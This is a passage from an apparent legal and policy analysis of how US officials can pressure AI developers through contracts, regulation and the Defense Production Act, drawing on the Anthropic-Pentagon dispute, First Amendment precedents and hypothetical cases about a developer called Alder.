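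The Court returned to the problem in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018. Vullo allegedly raised a range of insurance violations and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. It looked at whether a reasonable person would take her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been using four factors, none of them decisive on its own:

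- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the listener;
- whether the listener took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Officials may still try to persuade a company, and may criticise it as harshly as they like. But the Court rejected two excuses that an official might use with an AI company. The first was that Lloyd's had apparently broken insurance law. The Court said Vullo could not use even real violations to suppress the NRA's speech. The second was that she had offered leniency rather than threatened punishment. The Court said that an inducement can be coercive, as a threat can. This goes further than Nozick, because a promise to ignore a real violation leaves the violator better off than it is entitled to be, which makes the promise an offer by the moral baseline.

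The NRA won on the principle but did not get damages. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo had immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

About four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing (the right to bring the case). They needed to show that a particular official's pressure was connected to a platform's decision about their own posts, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure began.

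A developer that an official has threatened directly would have little trouble showing standing, but its customers might find it harder. If a newspaper loses a feature of the AI model it uses after officials pressure the developer, it will struggle to prove that the pressure caused the loss, particularly if the developer says it had been planning the change anyway.

*Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the free speech group and its allies filed in support of Anthropic, cites an April 2026 ruling from Illinois. That dispute was over tools for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and the judge found that federal officials had probably used coercion to get the plaintiffs removed from online platforms. The brief also cites *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), in which a sheriff wrote to credit card companies urging them to stop serving a website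 that carried sex advertisements. The appeals court compared this to killing someone by "cutting off his oxygen supply rather than shooting him". An official who wanted to silence an AI developer could send a similar letter to its cloud provider or chip supplier.

### Conditions on benefits

Officials can also pressure a speaker directly by attaching a condition to a benefit they are free to refuse. Robert Sindermann taught at a public college in Texas on one-year contracts, and the college did not renew his contract after he publicly criticised its governing board. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no right to the job just because he had taught there before, but that the college still could not withhold it because of his speech. Under this rule, called the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not withhold even an optional benefit to make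 someone give up a constitutional right. Sindermann's baseline was therefore a renewal decision made for permissible reasons, rather than renewal itself.

The government has more latitude with its employees than with other people. An Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Court weighed his interest in speaking as a citizen against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him.

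Two cases in 1996 extended this protection to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners in print. He said they ended his contract because of his criticism. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the Court held that he could sue and that judges should apply the *Pickering* balance. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a towing company said it lost its place on the city's towing list because its owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign. The Court allowed that claim to proceed too.

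A contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial reason for what the government did. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Lin thought this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone well beyond ending a contract, but she found that Anthropic would win under it too. When she asked at the hearing whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" an answer.

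*Umbehr* covers companies that already do business with the government. The Court expressly left open whether a new bidder has the same protection, and appeals courts have since disagreed. An AI start-up that has never had a federal contract may therefore have a weaker claim than Anthropic did.

Officials also have a better chance of defeating a retaliation claim if they keep their hostility out of the official record. Lin distinguished a 2026 case in which federal employees' unions challenged an executive order. The Ninth Circuit found that the order had a legitimate basis in national security and that hostile remarks in accompanying talking points did not prove retaliation.

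#### Conditions that reach outside the programme

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned money that Congress gave to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups worked with prostitutes and feared that the statement would drive them away. The Court distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The government could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution, but it could not require a group to profess opposition to prostitution in all its work.

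The Court contrasted this with *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which let the government bar family planning clinics in a programme it funded from discussing abortion as an option. The clinics' operators could still discuss it separately, with other money. A condition on the government's copy of an AI company's model looks like the one in *Rust*, while a condition on every copy looks like the one in *Alliance for Open Society*.

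*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is a strong precedent for the government. Law schools had restricted military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. Congress told universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money. The Court unanimously upheld this condition, reasoning that Congress could attach it to funding because it could have required access directly. The Court added that hosting a recruiter is mostly conduct rather than speech, and that nobody would assume the school agreed with the military. The Pentagon could make a similar argument about a company that lets it use an AI model.

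### The orders against law firms

In the spring of 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers he disliked. These orders are the closest comparison to the measures against Anthropic, because they also combined the use of contracts, security clearances and access to the government.

The 6 March 2025 order against Perkins Coie directed agencies to suspend security clearances for the firm's employees, limit their access to government buildings, and end contracts with the firm's clients where legally possible. It also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firm. All fifteen of the firm's biggest clients held federal contracts or subcontracts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025). The government could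 therefore take away much of the firm's business without being one of its customers.

Some law firms made deals with the White House, including promises of free legal work for causes the President favoured. Four others sued, and each won before a different judge. In May, Judge Beryl Howell held that the order against Perkins Coie was retaliation and viewpoint discrimination. She also found that it violated clients' right to choose their lawyers, denied the firm due process and unlawfully forced contractors to reveal their dealings with it. Judge John Bates found that the order against Jenner & Block required the firm to "change its speech or suffer a serious injury to its livelihood", according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025). Jenner received 40% of its income from government contractors. Judges Richard Leon and Loren AliKhan then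 struck down the orders against WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey.

In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) cited all four rulings when it blocked the government from summarily revoking the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents federal employees and whistleblowers.

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals over the law firm executive orders, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. At the hearing on 14 May, the department argued that judges have no authority over security clearances, and that the Constitution does not protect a firm's decision to hire lawyers who, in the President's view, have behaved improperly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting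 Over Security Queried by Judges* reported that the judges pressed both sides on the clearances and asked the government whether it was relying on national security or on a vaguer "national interest". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks, but the court had apparently not ruled by early December. Neomi Rao, one of the three judges, joined the ruling against Anthropic in September.

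Even if the D.C. Circuit upholds these rulings, a developer could rely on only parts of them. Arguing for a client is plainly speech, and the right to a lawyer has no equivalent in the software market. The parts about retaliation and pressure on contractors apply much more readily to a developer.

### Commercial choices

Suppose an agency refuses to renew a developer's contract unless the developer cuts its prices for hospitals, stops selling to a foreign bank or adds a feature for all its customers. None of these demands concerns speech, so *Vullo*, *Perry* and *Umbehr* would be of little help to the developer.

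Courts used to protect a company's choices about how to run its business. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), one of the early unconstitutional conditions cases, California let a haulier with a private contract to carry citrus fruit use the public roads only if it accepted the duties of a carrier open to everybody, and the Supreme Court struck down that condition. But the doctrine protects a right only as strongly as the Constitution does, and in the 1930s the Court stopped giving strong protection to business freedom. Today almost any rational reason will justify an ordinary economic regulation. The Court still distinguishes business conduct from speech about it. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), it treated a limit on what shops may charge as regulation of conduct, but a rule about how they describe their prices as regulation of speech.

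Even a demand that touches on opinion can survive a legal challenge if the court sees it as a rule about conduct. A judge in Maryland refused to block an order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The judge found that the challengers had not shown that the order was likely to violate their free speech rights.

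A company that officials single out for a commercial demand has a few other constitutional arguments. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village would connect a homeowner to its water supply only if she gave it a 33-foot strip of land, though it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Court let her sue for irrational and unequal treatment. But in 2008 it refused to allow such claims by government employees, and an appeals court soon applied the same reasoning to contractors. A company can also invoke due process if officials label it a danger or bar it from competing, and the property tests for permits if officials demand land or money. For most commercial demands, though, it has to rely on statutes and purchasing rules.

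### Is a model's restriction speech?

A developer's legal protection may therefore depend on whether its restrictions on a model count as speech. The argument that they do is stronger for some kinds of restrictions than for others.

Public statements about the restrictions are the easiest case. Lin held that Anthropic's statements were protected, including what it told the Pentagon about its red lines during negotiations. She did not decide whether the restrictions themselves are speech, and she left open Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination by the government.

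The restrictions a developer trains into a model are harder. FIRE argues that people at Anthropic chose the data and principles that shape Claude's answers, much as editors choose what goes into a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they decide which posts to show and which to leave out. If that reasoning covers a model, then making a developer remove a refusal would be compelled speech, like making a newspaper print an article. (Perkins Coie, the law firm from the 2025 order, wrote FIRE's brief.)

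There are good reasons to doubt that *Moody* goes so far. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, questioned whether a platform still expresses itself when it leaves decisions to an AI whose judgments nobody at the company made. In 2025, in a case over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Models also often do things that nobody would call expressive. A filter that stops a model from steering a drone is closer to a safety device than to a statement of opinion. FIRE's stronger example of expression is a safeguard that stops a model from unmasking people who criticise the government anonymously online, since a developer might well build one to express a view about liberty.

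A usage policy is the weakest candidate for protection as speech. The text of the policy is speech, but a clause limiting what a customer may do with a product is a contract term, and contract terms mostly regulate conduct. The Court said in *FAIR* that conduct does not become speech merely because people use words to carry it out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over this kind of contractual restriction, since the company could not enforce its policy technically. FIRE describes the Pentagon as demanding a change in what Claude can be made to say, but that description fits a demand for retraining better than a demand for a contractual right. Still, a company may adopt a usage policy to take a public stand, and officials who punish it for that stand are punishing speech, even if the clause itself regulates conduct.

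A developer has a much weaker compelled-speech argument against the terms of a government contract than against a law, because it can turn the contract down. A newspaper, for example, cannot escape a law that tells it what to print. The argument is also much stronger when the government threatens to take away something else the company needs.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer called Alder earns $5 billion a year, $50 million of it from one federal agency. Its usage policy bars customers from tracking individuals with location data bought from brokers, and the company has trained its model to refuse such requests. The agency wants to do this tracking, and its lawyers say that would be legal.

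#### The agency declines to buy

When the contract runs out, the agency switches to a rival whose model will do the tracking. Alder had no right to a new contract, so it is no worse off than its moral baseline. It also had an acceptable alternative, since it can manage without 1% of its revenue. It has no duress claim because it signed nothing.

Alder could argue that the trained refusals are speech and that the agency rejected it because of them. Even if a court agreed, the agency would probably win under the *Pickering* balancing test, because a customer has an obvious interest in buying a product that does the job.

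The result could change if Alder's chief executive had criticized the agency's surveillance in a newspaper and an official had then written that the company needed to learn a lesson. Alder already had a contract, so it could sue under *Umbehr*. The agency would then have to prove that it would have switched suppliers anyway. It might well succeed, because it did want a model that tracks people.

#### The agency will buy if Alder drops the restriction in the government's version

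This is a fairly ordinary offer. Alder can keep the restriction for everyone else and say publicly that it dislikes what the agency does. The condition defines what the agency is paying for, as in *Rust*, so it is probably lawful even if trained refusals are speech. If a separate version is expensive to train and test, Alder can include that cost in its price.

Timing could turn the offer into a threat. If the existing contract allowed the restriction and had a year to run, and the agency refused to pay for finished work until Alder gave in, Alder would be in Loral's position, though it would still have to show that it had no reasonable alternative. A company with $5 billion in revenue can usually afford to wait and sue for the money, but a start-up that needs the payment to pay its staff may not.

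#### The agency will buy only if Alder drops the restriction for every customer

By the baseline test this is still an offer, because Alder can refuse without losing anything it was entitled to. It is also easy to refuse. But the agency is now using its contract to decide what Alder sells to people who have nothing to do with the government. If the trained refusals are speech, Alder has a strong argument under *Alliance for Open Society* that the condition is unconstitutional, and it does not have to show that the money was too important to turn down. The law may therefore forbid this offer even though it is not coercive in Wertheimer's sense.

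If the refusals are not speech, Alder loses most of its constitutional argument. It would have to argue that the agency has no authority to buy on those terms, or that the demand is unrelated to the agency's needs. The agency might answer that it wants the same model as everyone else so that it gets updates and security fixes at the same time. That is a real reason to want a single version, but it doesn't explain why other customers, such as a shop in Ohio, need a model that can track people.

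An agency could get much the same result without asking for it, by demanding changes to the government's copy so extensive that Alder could afford to train only one model. Alder would find this demand much harder to challenge, because the contract would mention only the government's copy.

#### An official hints that a merger review depends on it

Alder has also agreed to buy a chip design company, and the Justice Department is reviewing the deal. A White House adviser calls to say that the review "would be a lot easier" if Alder were more flexible about location data.

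The law entitles Alder to a decision based on the merger's effect on competition. If the merger is harmless, the adviser is threatening to leave Alder worse off than such a decision would, and a long delay could kill the deal. That is coercion on nearly any account. If the merger is illegal, the adviser is offering a favour, but after *Vullo* a court could treat the offer as coercive too.

Most of the *Vullo* factors favour Alder. The adviser mentioned a consequence, and Alder took it as a threat. The adviser has no formal authority over mergers but works for a President who can dismiss the officials who review them, and a judge would probably give that weight. The adviser's wording was mild, which helps the government. But *Vullo* applies only if the adviser was trying to punish or suppress speech, and a request to change a contract term may not qualify. Alder would have a much better claim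 if the adviser had also asked it to stop criticising the agency.

If Alder signs, it could later claim duress, arguing that the adviser used the government's power for an illegitimate end. The government would reply that Alder could have refused and defended the merger in court, as AT&T did. If Alder refuses and the department sues, the judge will decide whether the merger harms competition, and may never hear about the phone call. Either way, Alder would have to prove what the adviser said, so a note its lawyer made during the call could matter more than the case law.

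## What limits does procurement law set?

If Alder can't show that a demand affects its speech, it can still argue that the agency has no authority to buy on those terms. Procurement law gives that argument some support, though more against a President who imposes a policy on every contractor than against one agency that specifies what it wants to buy.

### Economy and efficiency

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for government purchasing, as long as they serve the Act's aim of an economical and efficient system. In 1978 President Carter used it against inflation. He ordered companies with large federal contracts to follow wage and price guidelines that were voluntary for everyone else, and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), though it said it was not writing the President "a blank check".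 It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and the Act's aim, reasoning that suppliers that held down wages and prices would eventually charge the government less, even if agencies sometimes had to turn away the lowest bidder.

The court has applied the test generously since. In 2003 it upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about workers' rights over union dues, though it admitted that the link to efficiency might seem "attenuated".

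Other courts were stricter when President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish federal work on time. The Sixth Circuit said the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's own purchasing and does not let a President manage the health of contractors' staff. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits said such a far-reaching rule needed clearer authorisation from Congress. The Ninth Circuit accepted the government's argument, but withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the mandate in May 2023 and the case became moot. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld a $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts, so its objection to the vaccine rule did not extend to every condition on a contractor's workforce.

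A presidential requirement that AI models be accurate would pass any of these tests, since wrong answers waste agencies' time and money. A rule that the government's copy must not refuse lawful requests would probably pass too, because it describes the product the government is buying. A rule requiring Alder to remove its restriction on location tracking for every customer is much harder to defend. The government could argue under *Kahn* that a single version costs less to test and update, but the rule would fail under the Sixth Circuit's reading because it governs Alder's business with other customers.

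The nexus test does little to restrict the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, because the Pentagon has its own purchasing statutes and the term covers only the department's own use of a model.

### When buying becomes regulating

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not refuse to buy from companies because they had broken federal labour law three times in five years. States may not regulate labour relations that federal law already covers. Wisconsin argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Court found that it was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to what it bought from them.

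In *Boston Harbor* (1993), by contrast, the Court let a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour require its builders to accept a union agreement that included a ten-year promise not to strike. The Court treated the agency like any private owner who wants a large project finished on time. The requirement applied only to that project and was meant to help complete it.

The D.C. Circuit applied the distinction to a President in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). Bill Clinton had ordered agencies not to contract with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The government said such companies were less reliable suppliers. The court held that the order was regulation, because it set labour policy for thousands of companies, and that it conflicted with employers' right under federal law to hire replacements.

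By these standards, a restriction that applies only to the government's copy of a model resembles the Boston agreement, while a demand that covers every copy resembles Clinton's order. But the challengers in *Gould* and *Reich* won because a federal labour statute already covered the subject. No federal statute gives an AI developer the right to set its own usage policy, so Alder would have to find another law that the demand conflicts with.

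Congress can regulate through purchasing. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that it took an act of Congress to stop agencies from contracting with companies that rely on equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Hegseth announced a broader boycott of Anthropic without such legislation.

### Competition and bid protests

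The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to hold open competitions. An agency may include restrictive terms only to the extent that its needs require them. Alder could therefore file a protest before bids are due, arguing that the agency doesn't need Alder's other customers to have an unrestricted model.

Most protests go to the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress, which has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest normally holds up the contract, unless the agency finds that it can't wait. The office can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. The Court of Federal Claims, which also hears protests, can issue an injunction. Both the office and the court give agencies, especially military ones, a lot of room to define their own needs.

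Procurement law also favours companies that sell the same product to everyone. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to prefer commercial products, and they should generally accept a software company's standard licence. But agencies can reject licence terms that don't meet the government's needs, and they could use this exception against almost any usage policy they disliked.

The military can also avoid many of these limits. The "other transaction" agreements it often uses for AI are mostly outside the Government Accountability Office's review. Section 3252, one of the two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic, rules out bid protests when the Pentagon, citing national security, limits disclosure of its reasons. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that this bar would not stop Anthropic, partly because Hegseth had already published his reasons on social media.

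### Debarment

Debarment is the ordinary way to exclude a company from all federal contracts. An official can debar a company only for a cause listed in the regulations, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. The company gets notice of the reasons and 30 days to respond, and usually a hearing if important facts are in dispute. A debarment normally lasts no more than three years. An agency can suspend a company immediately while it investigates, but must then give the company a chance to respond.

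The regulations allow exclusion to protect the government from suppliers it cannot currently trust, but "not for purposes of punishment". A company that has fixed its problems therefore has a good argument against debarment. Refusing to agree to a contract term is not a listed cause for debarment.

Debarment is also narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. The rule quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California bars contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000, but exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. A contractor could still buy ordinary chatbot subscriptions from a developer debarred for fraud.

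Officials sometimes exclude a company without the formal procedure by repeatedly rejecting it for the same reason. Courts call this de facto debarment and can stop it. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) accused the Pentagon of effectively debarring Anthropic in this way. But Congress created the supply chain laws as a separate route to exclusion, so a court has to decide whether the agency met their terms.

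### Sanctions without legal authority

Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act forbids an agency from imposing a sanction except within its jurisdiction and "as authorized by law". The Act's definition of a sanction includes a prohibition or any other restrictive action that affects a person's freedom.

This helps a company when the President gives the order, because each agency that carries it out has to show which statute allowed it to. After Trump's post about Anthropic, for example, the Treasury Department announced it was cancelling its use of the company's products. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on its section 558 claim.

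If a company claims that an agency sanctioned it by no longer buying from it, the agency can reasonably reply that a customer who goes elsewhere has not sanctioned anybody. The company's claim is stronger against a permanent ban, because a ban also excludes it from purchases the agency has not yet considered.

### A company branded untrustworthy

Harm to a company's reputation is not enough, by itself, to support a due process claim. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave shopkeepers a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that he had no due process claim because the flyer had not changed his legal rights. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Court had ruled for a woman whom police had named as an excessive drinker in notices posted in liquor shops. The posting made it illegal to sell her alcohol, so she had also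 lost a legal right.

Lawyers call this combination of stigma and loss "stigma plus". A contractor usually loses the chance to compete. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), officials rejected a dairy company for military contracts because they thought it lacked integrity, and the company learned of the accusation only after it had lost the work. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have had notice and a chance to answer. A company may also have a claim if the stigma is so severe that it effectively shuts the company out of its trade.

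An official who calls a developer reckless on television has probably not violated due process, but one who also bars it from bidding may have. Both courts in Anthropic's dispute accepted that the company was entitled to a hearing, but they disagreed about whether it had to come before the exclusion. A successful due process claim guarantees only a hearing, so the agency can listen to the company, reject its arguments and exclude it again.

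### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat in February, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, relied on Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely gives its purchases this priority. A person who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, and the government can ask a court for an injunction. The Act protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by customers whose own orders came late as a result.

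The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition, that the President find a material to be "scarce and critical". The statute requires this finding before the government controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so the government would argue that a single order for the Pentagon's own use doesn't require one.

#### Supplying a model without restrictions

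The government's best case starts with the breadth of the Act, which covers services and technical information as well as goods and lets the President decide what national defence requires. The government could also argue that, because Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual, it would have been asking for the same model under a contract without them. It could add that Congress wrote the Act to stop suppliers from holding up the military in disputes over terms.

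The developer's strongest argument is that Title I determines whose order comes first but leaves the seller to decide what it sells. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and a usage policy is arguably one of those terms. Anthropic's looser policy for the Pentagon suggests that its terms were negotiable, but every military version had kept the two restrictions.

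The Act's history also helps the developer. The original Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A court might suspect that an order to hand over a model on the government's terms was an attempt to revive that power. Courts have also become less willing to find large new powers in old emergency laws. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include tariffs.

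The government can plausibly argue for access to a model that a developer already sells, but the regulation on terms of sale is a serious obstacle.

#### Retraining a model

The government might need more than access to a model without the contract terms. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, restrictions that Anthropic encodes into Claude have stopped it from performing some tasks that government users requested. The government would need the developer to build something new to remove trained refusals.

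The regulations let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. A developer could argue that it doesn't supply a model without refusals. It could also argue that the order compels speech and that, unlike a contract, it can't decline the order.

The government's case for forced retraining is considerably weaker than its case for access. It could cite March 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors accept an order for ventilators, which the company had not made before. It could also argue that retraining is a service developers already perform, since they routinely fine-tune models for customers. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with another company, and it did not fight the order in court. A developer's researchers could also resign rather than do the work, since Title I does not cover employment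 contracts.

No court has ruled on either question.

#### The Act's status

The power to compel orders under the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. A stopgap funding bill extended the deadline from 30 September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) and became law on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress usually renews the Act, but let it lapse for several weeks as recently as October and November 2025. A few provisions never expire, including section 708 on voluntary agreements (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

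A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit compulsory orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. In June, Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Prints 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. It would have made Hegseth's threat only slightly harder to carry out, because the President decides when to declare a national emergency.

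### Where the protection runs out

None of these rules entitles a company to a new contract. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged the minimum wages the Labor Department set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court refused to hear their complaint because the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Congress has since given bidders the right to protest, but an agency that runs a fair competition can still prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions.

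The Pentagon can also narrow a company's market without excluding the company. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude as a general tool for writing military software. They added that the Pentagon could forbid that use separately, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

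Judges are also reluctant to overrule the military on security, which is partly why the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion in April.

A company with an existing contract is only a little safer, because the government can end the contract for convenience. The company can allege bad faith, but judges presume that officials acted honestly and require clear and convincing evidence otherwise. If an agency wrongly ends a contract for cause, a court will usually treat the termination as one for convenience, so the company still can't recover its expected profits.

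Contract claims go first to the agency's contracting officer, then to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The board or court can award money but generally cannot order the agency to take the supplier back. A developer that wants to challenge both a policy and the loss of its contract may have to bring the two challenges in separate courts. The Supreme Court split a dispute over cancelled research grants this way in 2025.

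Much of the harm may fall outside the contract. According to *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted in its April ruling that Anthropic was losing federal contracts and business customers, and that these losses were irreparable because the government could not be made to pay for them later.

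## How well does the pressure work?

Anthropic's Pentagon contract could supply only a small share of the company's revenue. It could pay at most $200 million over two years, an average of $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so the contract could have supplied about 0.15% of it. The share was larger when the company signed the contract. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, and $25 million would have been almost 2% of that.

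The wider measures were much more dangerous to Anthropic. It estimated that the full set would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If "several" means three, that is thirty times what the contract could pay in a year, and most of the loss would have come from decisions by contractors and other customers. Read literally, Hegseth's order also covered Amazon and Nvidia. Losing them would have deprived Anthropic of much of the computing power it needs to earn any revenue.

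Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It does not have to pay all this at once, but it needs its revenue to keep growing and investors to keep supplying money. An official who makes customers or investors slightly more nervous could therefore hurt it more than one who cancels all its federal contracts.

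### The price of a year's delay

A permit can also be worth more than a contract. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, or about $14 million for each day of delay. Two days of delay would then cost more than the Pentagon could pay Anthropic in a quarter.

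The research firm SemiAnalysis has published revenue figures that can serve as a rough check. In a later article, it described how much more companies pay for computing power during a shortage.

| Estimate | What it measures | One gigawatt for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Lifetime value lost, scaled up from 100 megawatts | More than $5 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, earlier article | Revenue of an AI cloud | $10 billion to $12 billion |
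| SemiAnalysis, later article | Price of scarce computing power that is available soon | Up to $50 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, later article | What OpenAI or Anthropic could earn by selling access to models | More than $100 billion |

The Carnegie figure is the best guide to the actual loss. The revenue figures overstate it, because a delayed data centre has no electricity bill and may earn some of the missing revenue later. But $5 billion is probably too low for 2026, when a developer without its own capacity has to rent it at a premium. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term deals.

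Federal officials can seldom delay a project by a whole year, because states issue most of the permits. If they delay it by two months, the company may be unable to prove that they were to blame, because data centres are often late anyway. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, from a newsletter by occamedge, reports that custom-built ones run about ten months late on average, for reasons that include the supply chain and the grid.

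### The steel price rise of 1962

President Kennedy used contracts and antitrust together against the steel industry. His administration had just helped persuade the steelworkers' union to accept a modest pay deal, hoping the companies would then hold prices down. On 10 April 1962 Roger Blough, the chairman of US Steel, told Kennedy that the company was raising prices by about 3.5%. Most of its large competitors followed the next day.

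Kennedy wanted the steel price increases withdrawn. The Pentagon began moving orders to companies that had not raised prices, and gave one for submarine armour plate to Lukens Steel, the company that had lost the 1940 case about the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. The Justice Department announced a grand jury investigation into possible price-fixing. FBI agents woke a reporter at about three in the morning to ask what the president of Bethlehem Steel had said about prices.

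On 13 April Inland Steel, whose executives had been getting calls from officials, said it would not raise its prices. Bethlehem withdrew its increase that afternoon, and US Steel did the same within hours.

Kennedy made his motive public when he attacked the companies at a press conference and said the price increase would harm the country. It is harder to tell which pressure worked. Once Inland had decided to sell for less, US Steel would have lost customers whatever the Pentagon or the grand jury did, so the calls to Inland may have mattered more than the threats. The victory was also temporary, since steel companies raised many of their prices a year later and Kennedy did not fight them.

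### Nvidia's revenue and Intel's shares

In 2025 the Trump administration got money from one chip maker and shares from another, using export licences and grants.

In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

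The deal had obvious legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. But the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences, and they preferred keeping 85% of the revenue to having none. The government gained little from the H20 because China discouraged its companies from buying it. In December 2025 Trump announced similar terms for a stronger chip, the H200, with 25% going to the government. The next month he imposed the 25% as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries, which avoids taxing the export directly.

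Officials argued that selling China less advanced chips would keep it dependent on American technology. That may be a good reason to grant a licence, but it doesn't explain the payment, because giving the US Treasury a share of the price doesn't make a chip in China any safer.

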